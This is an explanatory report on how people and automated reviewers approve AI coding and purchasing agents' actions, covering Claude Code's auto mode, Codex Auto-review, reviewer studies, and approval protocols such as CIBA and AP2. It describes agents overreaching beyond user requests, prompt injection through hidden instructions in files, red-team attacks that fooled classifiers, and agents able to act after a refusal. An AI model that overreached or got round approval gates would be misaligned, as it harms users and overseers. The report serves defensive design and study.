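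The testers had little reason to protect the project, because it wasn't theirs and contained nothing they would miss. They may also reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers might well be more careful with their employer's database.

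Other features of the experiment, however, may have helped testers catch more than users would in ordinary work. People usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes often look like reasonable steps towards what the user wanted. Each tester faced only one such command, so the experiment can't show whether people get better at spotting them after missing one.

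Anthropic also gives no rate of false blocks for these sessions, and a reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The March figure of 0.4% makes it unlikely that auto mode was blocking indiscriminately, but that figure comes from a different set of actions and an earlier version.

None of this is likely to reverse the result. People would need a catch rate on their own projects more than six times their rate in the experiment to match auto mode's 89%, and tripling it would only bring it to 41%. Typical users probably catch far fewer obviously dangerous commands than the classifier does. The experiment didn't include careful experts or subtly dangerous commands, so it's still unknown how an expert would compare with the classifier on those.

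Auto mode missed 17% in March and 11% in August. It may have improved, but the two figures don't establish that. The 52 actions in March were real overreach by agents trying to do what their users had asked, and it was usually hard to judge how far the user's permission went. The commands in August were blatant, and the testers presumably hadn't asked for anything like them. The March sample is also so small that the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and Anthropic changed the system between the two tests.

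### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that the model graded 7 out of 10 or higher, such as deleting rows from a live database.

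Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from real projects, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. They could differ even if both modes were equally safe. In a hypothetical case, each mode has 10,000 sessions, and serious harm occurs in six of them. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all six harmful ones in each mode, harm appears in 6% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode sessions could attract more flags because they run longer. Anthropic doesn't publish the rate at which it flagged sessions in each mode.

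Users also chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in experience and in the work they did. In manual mode, a person didn't necessarily approve the harmful command. Roughly half of users had rules that let some commands run without review, and the broad rules still apply in manual mode. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing auto mode with no review at all. That would still be a reason to prefer auto mode to manual mode as people use it, but it wouldn't show that people judge commands worse than the classifier when they review them.

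### What outsiders have found

No outside group seems to have repeated the experiment with people. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which describes itself as the first independent evaluation of the classifier, reports a miss rate well above 17%. Its tasks were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had authorised, so that rate doesn't necessarily apply to everyday work. The result is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the classifier has the most trouble judging the limits of what a user has consented to.

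Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode for two weeks under an arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. Across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. These were synthetic attacks built to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't the miss rate for ordinary mistakes.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses auto mode as a baseline for a different approval system, but runs auto mode with another company's model as the classifier. The comparison therefore tests Anthropic's rules rather than the product people use.

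In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach anything valuable, which limits the loss nobody can undo (H in the formula for a gate), whatever the reviewer's catch rate.

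### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works roughly as Willison recommends. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs by default in a *sandbox*, a restriction that the operating system enforces. The sandbox usually gives Codex access to the current project but not to the network, and Codex needs approval only to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends approval requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

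Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 Codex actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, it would have asked 720 times. The drop from 720 requests to three is consistent with their overall estimate that Auto-review makes Codex stop for a person about 200 times less often.

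| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no review | Reading, searching, edits inside the project | Whatever the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible updates and the results of its actions |
| When repeated refusals stop it | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
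| Wrongly stopped | 0.4% of harmless actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The last two rows can't show which product is better. Codex's 0.9% is a share of requests to leave the sandbox, which are riskier than the average action, and it is based on the assumption that users were right to approve. If users approve by reflex, some of those denials may have been correct. Synthetic overreach may also be easier to recognise than real overreach.

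A person's approval carries less weight under Auto-review than at an ordinary prompt. If the automated reviewer denies an action, the user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer then evaluates it again. The reviewer takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee. Its testers misled the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues say it doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

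Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison of the two products from Trajectory Labs, using versions from July 2026. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The results reveal little about how well auto mode's reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without one. Without a reviewer, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

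### Who still gets asked

Anthropic first offered auto mode in Claude Code as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. Within a few months, on 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, though large organisations and API customers still had to switch it on. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those three plans the following week, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before the change reached them.

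The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide whose latest edition was checked against the software as of 12 November, reports that interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. Manual approval is still the default for non-interactive runs, for agents that developers build with Anthropic's toolkit, and for a configuration meant for US health data. Users and administrators can change the default. As of May 2026, Codex users had to turn on Auto-review themselves.

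Claude Code's default setting now puts users on the loop, whereas in July it had them approve each command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment doesn't show that they would do this well, but someone who gets one such request a week, about a system she is responsible for, is in a very different position from a paid tester on her fiftieth prompt.

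## Experiments on helping people catch harmful actions

Professional testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The permission prompt may have been a poor way to ask them, in which case a better one could raise the catch rate. Or the testers may have been poor reviewers, which would be more reason to leave the decision to software or to make actions reversible.

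Most approval prompts give the reviewer little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examines what commercial agents show in their prompts. By default, ChatGPT's Actions feature and the general-purpose agent Manus ask whether to allow an action and give almost no context. Claude Code shows the raw command, which a programmer may understand but most other people won't. The most informative prompts show every change to a file, or a plan in ordinary language, but requests to approve a single command are far more common.

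The same survey finds a weakness in each common way of reducing prompts. An "always allow" button permanently widens what the agent may do, and only two of the 21 products in the survey let users narrow those permissions again. Approving a whole plan hides the individual steps. Anthropic reports that a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but a sandbox protects users only if its boundaries are correct. The survey recommends estimating the risk of each action and asking only about the risky ones. No product fully did this in April 2026, although Codex came close by asking only when an action would leave its sandbox.

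### Showing the history and the consequence

Even a careful reviewer sometimes can't recognise a harmful action from the approval prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

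To test whether a better display helps, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each to one of four displays. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe, so each percentage below comes from 120 decisions by 20 people.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
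| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their consequence summarised | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the summary stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this would break the rule.

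Most of the improvement came from the evidence. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the full log, probably too much to be chance. About half of that drop came from adding the exact details of the action, and the other half came from adding the log and the user's instruction together. The experiment therefore can't show how much the log helped by itself, and some reviewers may only have needed a reminder of the rule.

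The effect of the summary is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points, but the plausible range is from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The summary seemed to save about five seconds per decision compared with the log. It gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, as reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests with either display.

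Reviewers took more than twice as long with the full log as with the short description. They also refused 15 legitimate requests instead of ten, though that difference could be chance. These drawbacks matter more when harm is rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 requests are harmful and people behave as they did in the study. Replacing the short description with the full log would stop about two more harmful actions, but it would also add roughly 60 hours of review and 400 mistaken refusals. In practice, people who almost never see a harmful request would probably refuse fewer requests, both harmful and legitimate. The full log makes sense for a few requests with serious consequences, but not for every command.

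Another difficulty with the summary is that the software writing it must track where each file came from and compare the action with what happened earlier. Software that can do this can often decide without a person. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor recognised 107 of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, successful attacks fell from 52 to six out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to seven for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

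Hossain and colleagues suggest that people should decide the cases where the monitor's records are incomplete, which accounted for six of the 120 violations. This would be a good use of a reviewer's time, but their experiment didn't test it, because the volunteers always received complete and correct evidence. A confidently worded summary that omitted something might mislead reviewers more than the command alone would. The monitor also depends on good records. When it had a record of only part of what the agent did, it recognised 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69.

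### Letting people write their own rules

A designer can have people decide in advance which actions to allow, instead of improving each prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of its 18 actions were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond the request, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

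One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer that never refused an action, but either allowed it or passed it to the participant. The reviewer allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

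| | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer first | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules got fewer prompts but blocked less overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who reviewed every action, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1. The gap between the rules and the automated reviewer was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules also didn't reliably save time, partly because participants had to write them first, which would matter less over months of use.

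The protection was weak mainly because most of the rules left the decision to participants when an action came up. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They were therefore prompted about 199 of the 245 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so 148 went ahead in total. "Never" rules blocked 31.

The whole gap comes from how often each group refused prompts. If the rule writers had refused as many of their 199 prompts as the people who were asked to approve every action, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than that group did.

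It isn't clear why they approved so much. The most cautious participants may have chosen "never", leaving the more permissive ones to answer the prompts, but that can't explain the overall gap because automatic refusals count towards the 39.6%. Perhaps writing rules made people feel a safeguard was already in place. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

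Recruitment is another possible concern, because Yan added 19 of the 35 rule writers after random assignment had ended. The gap was 25 points in the original randomised sample, so the later recruits didn't create it, although only 16 people in that sample wrote rules.

An action can also be "overreach" without being harmful. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome, but only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling. A participant who approved the lounge pass may have wanted one, and a low rate of blocking is less worrying if people were glad of the extra help. There was also no real money or data at stake.

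Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. For purchases, "never" would have blocked necessary ones along with unnecessary ones, and "allow" would have let both through. But the assistant only tried to access private information it didn't need, so "never" would have blocked all of that overreach without blocking anything necessary. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for private information. They couldn't know what the assistant would try to access when they wrote the rule, and they may have wanted to decide case by case.

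Yan suggests showing people examples of what an "ask" rule will send back to them, and using their repeated answers to propose narrower rules, such as always allowing messages to one particular person. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a veto window, a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The study didn't test any of these ideas. A real product would also need software to sort an agent's tools into categories. Yan's sorting model would have let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

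The automated reviewer removed eight harmless prompts from the day, but people who worked with it didn't catch more overreach than people who answered all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause approval fatigue, so removing some might help only in longer sessions.

People without software training blocked about 60% of overreach when they approved every action, while the professional testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, which probably helped. But seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, whereas each tester faced one planted command among many ordinary ones. Neither study separates the effect of the wording from the effect of how often harmful requests appear. Hossain and colleagues' experiment kept the share of unsafe requests at half under every display, and the display still made a large difference. So the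 low catch rates are at least partly due to how prompts present requests.

### Automation bias and time pressure

An agent that asks for permission is also recommending an action. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias can make people act on bad advice and overlook problems that the machine doesn't flag. An approver can make both mistakes at once by accepting a harmful proposal because nothing on the screen warns against it.

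Wrong advice has a smaller measured effect than the catch rates for agents might suggest. In *Automation Bias* (2012), a systematic review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that it raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so people who would misjudge 20 of 100 cases alone would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice. But they would have been working on those cases anyway and would often have had their own opinion. A user who delegates a task to an agent may have no opinion about the command it proposes, and can approve it with one click.

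Nine studies in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias and four didn't. Five of those nine used online workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend and who earn more if they finish quickly. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

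This somewhat supports the objection that Anthropic's testers didn't care about the project they were protecting. But experts can also miss errors in their own field, as the airline pilots did when they accepted their automation's mistakes. Thirteen studies with such different tasks also aren't enough to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of having something to lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

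*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, found that time pressure didn't make people follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the consequences worse. When participants in a hurry followed wrong advice, their performance fell by more than the time pressure alone would explain. AI assistance improved performance overall and appeared to offset some of the harm from hurrying, so removing it wouldn't necessarily have led to better decisions.

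The study notes that its way of simulating time pressure may have affected the result. Its finding about severity also doesn't apply directly to permission prompts, because a pathologist can follow a bad estimate partly or completely, while an approver can only say yes or no. The airline pilots did miss more conflicts under time pressure, but the two experiments differ too much to really contradict each other. Neither justifies assuming that more time alone would fix a reviewer's judgement. Many users of coding agents have no external deadline when they approve a command within a second or two.

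### Asking approvers to think first

A prompt can also make people do some work before they answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that reviewers record their own view or decision before they see the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes moments, the prompt would also ask a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For the database deletion, an engineer might answer that no program has read the table for months. Writing that down could lead her to wonder whether anyone reads it once a year.

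The proposal is part of a broader argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does most of the work, its users practise the task less and know less about what is happening, so they become less able to spot mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that approvals can become training data. If a developer treats each approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries that people accept without much thought. Reviewers' mistakes would then make future agents harder to review.

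Their position paper reports no new experiment. The evidence for making people think first comes from studies of AI-assisted decisions, where researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing*. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 participants. One made people decide before they saw the AI's advice, another made them wait for the advice, and the third showed it only on request. Taken together, the three versions reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the measures were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

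Explanations are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that check code for security flaws, summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. This fits the results for the approval displays, where reviewers did better when the screen showed the facts they needed to check a request. An agent's account of why a command is safe doesn't help in the same way, because the reviewer can't quickly check it.

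Cognitive forcing may not work as well for people overseeing agents as it does for people receiving advice. Someone who receives advice on a diagnosis can make her own diagnosis first, but someone who delegated a task often can't say in advance which command the agent should run, although she may be able to say what it must not touch. Yan's rule writers did something similar by considering the consequences of whole categories of action beforehand, and they approved more overreach afterwards. They usually hadn't committed to an answer, though, so this is only weak evidence against the approach.

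Reflection also takes time. If every answer required 30 seconds of writing, the 720 requests in OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions would take six hours. The three requests that remained after automated review would take 90 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues want friction only at important moments, so their proposal would work well with a sandbox or an automated reviewer that first reduces the number of requests.

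A tired reviewer could still type "looks fine" every time. To detect this, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic used this method once, in its experiment. Using it routinely would give an organisation a running estimate of the share of errors its reviewers catch, which hardly any organisation has now. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also put employees under surveillance. Reviewers might also learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

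### How many requests to put to a reviewer

If a reviewer's attention is limited, asking them about one action can make them less likely to catch another. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe. The other 83 either needed approval or should never run, and the simulation counts them all as dangerous. A program, mostly an AI model, scores each action for risk. It allows actions that score below a chosen threshold and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer.

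The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action follows a formula:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far and C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches everything in the first 25 requests. Her catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions asked about at the best setting | Dangerous actions getting through at that setting | Dangerous actions getting through when asking about everything |
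|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, asking the reviewer about every action lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, while asking about only the riskiest 64% lets through about 35. With the second approach, the program allows some dangerous actions without asking, but the reviewer catches more of those she sees.

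This is because each extra request gives the reviewer a chance to catch a dangerous action but makes her less likely to catch later ones. Suppose the program considers asking about an action that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Even a perfect reviewer would catch only 0.1 dangerous actions on average from that request. If 20 dangerous actions are still to come while her attention is declining, the request lowers her chance of catching each of them by two percentage points, so she would miss 0.4 more of them on average and would do better not to see the request. If the action were 60% likely to be dangerous and she were still fairly alert, it would be worth asking about.

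This result follows from the formula, which Turan assumed rather than measured. If reviewers never tired, asking about everything would always catch the most. If they tired but recovered after a break, the best share of requests to ask about would depend on the schedule. In the model, five fresh reviewers who each took 25 of the 125 requests would catch every dangerous action. Turan presents the simulation as a reason to run a study with people, not as evidence of how they behave.

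Anthropic's testers did worse as a session went on, which supports the general idea that fatigue weakens review. But the model's percentages are probably too optimistic, because its simulated reviewer starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, which is still better than the testers did when they were freshest.

The simulation also depends on software that can tell which actions to ask a person about. Turan's program couldn't do this reliably on such difficult cases. To avoid allowing any dangerous action, it had to ask about nearly every safe one too. A stronger model did only slightly better.

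Part of the difficulty is that "dangerous" has no agreed meaning. The labels are Turan's own judgements. When an AI model labelled the same actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, the three agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers may agree more or less. An organisation that wants to ask fewer questions still has to decide whose idea of risk the software should follow.

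## Agents that wait for an absent approver

Once a sandbox or an automated reviewer has handled the routine actions, the few remaining requests may need approval from someone who isn't at the keyboard. Asynchronous approval holds the action until the approver answers. A long wait slows the agent and creates problems that rarely arise with an on-screen prompt. The computer running the agent may restart, the approver may never answer, and the facts behind the request may change before the action runs.

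For example, an agent buys equipment for a small company. At 10:00 it finds ten monitors at £180 each and proposes to pay the supplier £1,800. The finance manager, who must approve any purchase over £500, is on a train.

### Saving the agent's state

The request should state the exact action, including the supplier, items, total, account and delivery address. If the manager approved only "new monitors for the office", the agent would fill in these details after her decision.

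AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, describes how to pause the agent:

1. The software that runs the agent saves the proposed action in permanent storage, along with the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences.
2. The workflow issues a *task token*, which identifies this request, and pauses.
3. An approval app notifies the manager and shows her the saved information.
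4. When she decides, the app returns the token with a success or failure message, and the workflow resumes or stops.

An agent that only waits may be shut down before the approver answers. On one Amazon service, a program that blocks while it waits for a reviewer also stops responding to health checks, and the service ends the session after 15 minutes without a response. The agent has to wait in the background, or shut down and restart from its saved state.

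Pausing a purchasing agent until a manager approves protects the company only if the agent has no other way to pay. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection but leave the agent able to act. If the agent already holds the company's card details, the manager's review is only advisory, because the agent can still pay after she refuses. The payment software should therefore require proof of her approval.

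AWS gives differing advice on which actions need approval. The guidance above suggests a reviewer even for low-risk changes, but *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets an agent take low-risk, reversible actions without approval and requires it only for high-risk or irreversible ones. The second policy makes better use of a reviewer, since approval adds little when an action is easy to reverse.

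AWS also warns against relying solely on a language model to judge whether a request is risky if the model reads the same untrusted content as the agent. Text on a supplier's web page, for example, could cause the model to treat a purchase as routine. AWS wants fixed rules to determine the final decision, whereas Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review leave much of that judgement to a language model.

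### The request on the manager's phone

The approval app also needs to know that the person answering is really the manager. A common way to check is *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* (CIBA), a standard in which a program asks for permission and a person grants it on a separate device. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, give examples such as a bank teller who needs to identify a customer. The standard predates today's AI agents but suits them well:

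1. The agent's software sends a request to an identity provider, the service that manages the company's logins. The request names the manager and the access that the agent wants.
2. The provider immediately returns a request number and the number of seconds until the request expires.
3. The provider contacts the manager's phone. She proves who she is, for instance with a fingerprint, and approves or refuses.
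4. The agent's software collects the result, either by asking repeatedly (every five seconds by default) or after a notification. If she approved, it receives an *access token*, a digital key to the service that it wants to use.

Auth0, which sells login software, recommends CIBA in *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* because the agent can do other work while it waits for approval. Using a separate device also improves security, because an agent that controls the manager's computer could click a button there but can't supply her fingerprint on her phone.

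CIBA products may be designed for an approver who has her phone in her hand. In Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs*, requests expire after 120 seconds by default and 300 seconds at most. If the manager's train spends six minutes in a tunnel, she can miss the request. For longer absences, the paused workflow has to keep the purchase on hold and send a new CIBA request when she opens the app.

The phone may also show her very little. CIBA includes an optional *binding message*, a short text shown on both devices so that the user can match them. Ping Identity limits it to eight characters and doesn't allow a pound sign or a comma, so the message can't even include "£1,800". Auth0's sample code puts a whole question in the same field. ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity scheme, makes the message mandatory and requires it to state the purpose readably, but for sharing identity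 details, not for payments. CIBA permits extra fields, and a company that uses it for purchases should send the full details in one of those fields or display them in the approval app. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only a short description approved 55% of unsafe requests.

Someone who knew the manager's phone number might try to wear her down with unwanted requests. CIBA's optional defence is a *user code*, a secret that the program must supply before the provider will contact her phone. But the program must not store the code and has to ask her for it each time, so an agent can't use this defence when its approver is away. The agent has to prove its own identity to the provider instead.

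CIBA doesn't tie the approval to one action. The request number works only once, but an access token typically works for any number of calls until it expires. An agent with a token that allows "payments" could therefore pay for the monitors and then for something else. The payment software has to limit the approval to this purchase.

### When nobody answers

CIBA returns one error if the user refuses a request and another if the request expires. The agent can reasonably ask again after an expiry, which may mean only that the user's battery was flat. But if she refused, she made a decision about the purchase, and repeating the request pressures her to change it.

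Either way the agent gets no token, so under CIBA silence blocks the action. The workflow around it can do something else, such as asking another reviewer or going ahead. Suppose that each reviewer answers 90% of requests in time and catches half of the harmful ones she answers. With these invented numbers, the choices compare as follows:

| When time runs out | Harmful purchases stopped | Harmless purchases blocked because nobody answered |
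|---|---|---|
| Block the purchase | 55% | 10% |
| Ask a second reviewer, then block | 50.5% | 1% |
| Go ahead | 45% | 0% |

Blocking stops the most harm, partly because it stops every purchase that nobody reviewed. Escalation prevents slightly less harm but lets nearly all the harmless purchases through. Escalation works less well if the second reviewer knows less about the purchase or assumes that someone else is dealing with it, as happened with Citigroup's covering desk.

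An agent that goes ahead without a reply turns the approval gate into a veto window, even if the manager's screen still shows "approve". The 45% is also probably too optimistic, because reviewers tend to miss requests at night, on holidays and during emergencies, and an attacker who has manipulated the agent can choose one of those times.

When an approver doesn't respond, AWS advises escalating or falling back to a safe default, which it says is typically blocking the action. But blocking isn't always safe, such as when an agent is waiting to pay an electricity bill and the supplier is about to cut off the power. A company might let the agent pay that bill after a timeout, but only to that supplier and only up to a limit.

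### When the price changes

The manager approves at 10:40, and her approval is valid for two hours. But the supplier's website is down, so the agent can't order yet.

If the site comes back at 14:00, the approval has expired and the agent must ask again, whatever has or hasn't changed. If it comes back at noon, the approval is still valid, and the result depends on what happened in between:

| Change by noon | Result |
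|---|---|
| The supplier raised the price to £195 each | The total is now £1,950. It doesn't match the £1,800 that the manager approved, so the payment software refuses it |
| A £900 bill reduced the account balance from £2,500 to £1,600 | The purchase still matches, but a fresh check shows that the account can't cover it |
| A colleague ordered monitors from another shop | The payment goes through, unless the software also checks the company's other orders |

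Binding the approval to exact details protects against changes to the purchase itself. Rechecking catches changes in the surrounding facts, but only those someone thought to check. Expiry limits how long anything can go wrong unnoticed.

Software commonly binds an approval to the approved details by computing a *hash*, a short code that changes if any of those details change. Just before paying, the software computes the hash again and compares the two. The details must include the payee's account number, or the agent could send £1,800 to the wrong company. The final balance check should be part of the payment, as it is when a bank refuses to overdraw an account. If the agent checks the balance first and pays a few seconds later, another payment can reduce the balance in the meantime.

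Exact binding works badly when prices change quickly. If changes arrive at random, once every T minutes on average, the chance that the price is the same after a wait of L minutes is

e^(−L/T).

With a half-hour wait and a price that changes every two hours, the approval still matches the price 78% of the time. If the price changes every ten minutes, the approval matches only 5% of the time, and the agent would need about 20 requests on average to complete one purchase. A drop in price would also void the approval. The manager could instead approve "up to £1,900", which is pre-authorisation with a narrow limit, or the supplier could hold the price for an hour.

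An approved purchase can also go wrong if the agent pays and then crashes before recording the payment. When it restarts, its saved state shows the purchase as approved by the manager but unpaid, so it pays another £1,800. Jarmak's remedy is to record the intended payment with a unique identifier before sending it. After a crash, the agent retries with the same identifier, and the payment service returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. If the service doesn't support this, someone needs to find out whether the first payment went through before the agent tries again.

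### Amount and payee in European payments

EU payment law has required this kind of binding since 2019. Under *strong customer authentication*, a person who pays electronically generally has to prove her identity with at least two independent elements, which can be something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as a phone) or something she is (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, a further rule, *dynamic linking*, requires that she see the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code work only for that amount and payee. If this rule had applied to the monitors, the rise from £1,800 to £1,950 would have required a new authentication.

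The rule doesn't cover everything that matters to a buyer. A supplier could send five monitors instead of ten for the same amount, and the code would still be valid. One exemption also lets a bank skip the procedure for online payments of up to €30, until the exempted payments since the last authentication exceed €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank applies. An agent that makes many small purchases would soon reach that limit. The EU is replacing the directive behind these rules, and its negotiators reached a provisional deal in November 2025.

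Dynamic linking works well for the manager on the train, who can look at an amount and confirm it, but much less well for an absent buyer, such as one who wants her agent to buy at three in the morning if the price falls.

### Signed permission for a present or absent buyer

Google announced its *Agent Payments Protocol* (AP2) in September 2025 to cover both situations. Version 0.2 added support for purchases made while the buyer is absent, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that a working group at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, will develop AP2 further. The group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will also develop Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's framework for recording what a user approved.

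AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the buyer's permission into two signed documents. A *Checkout Mandate* proves to the merchant that the agent may buy these goods, and a *Payment Mandate* proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. The merchant signs the cart, and both final mandates are tied to a hash of it, so changing the goods or the price invalidates both mandates. AP2 therefore binds the purchase more tightly than dynamic linking, which covers only the amount and the payee.

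| | Buyer present | Buyer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer approves | The final cart and the payment | Conditions that the purchase must meet |
| Who signs the final mandates | Usually the buyer | The agent, with its own key |
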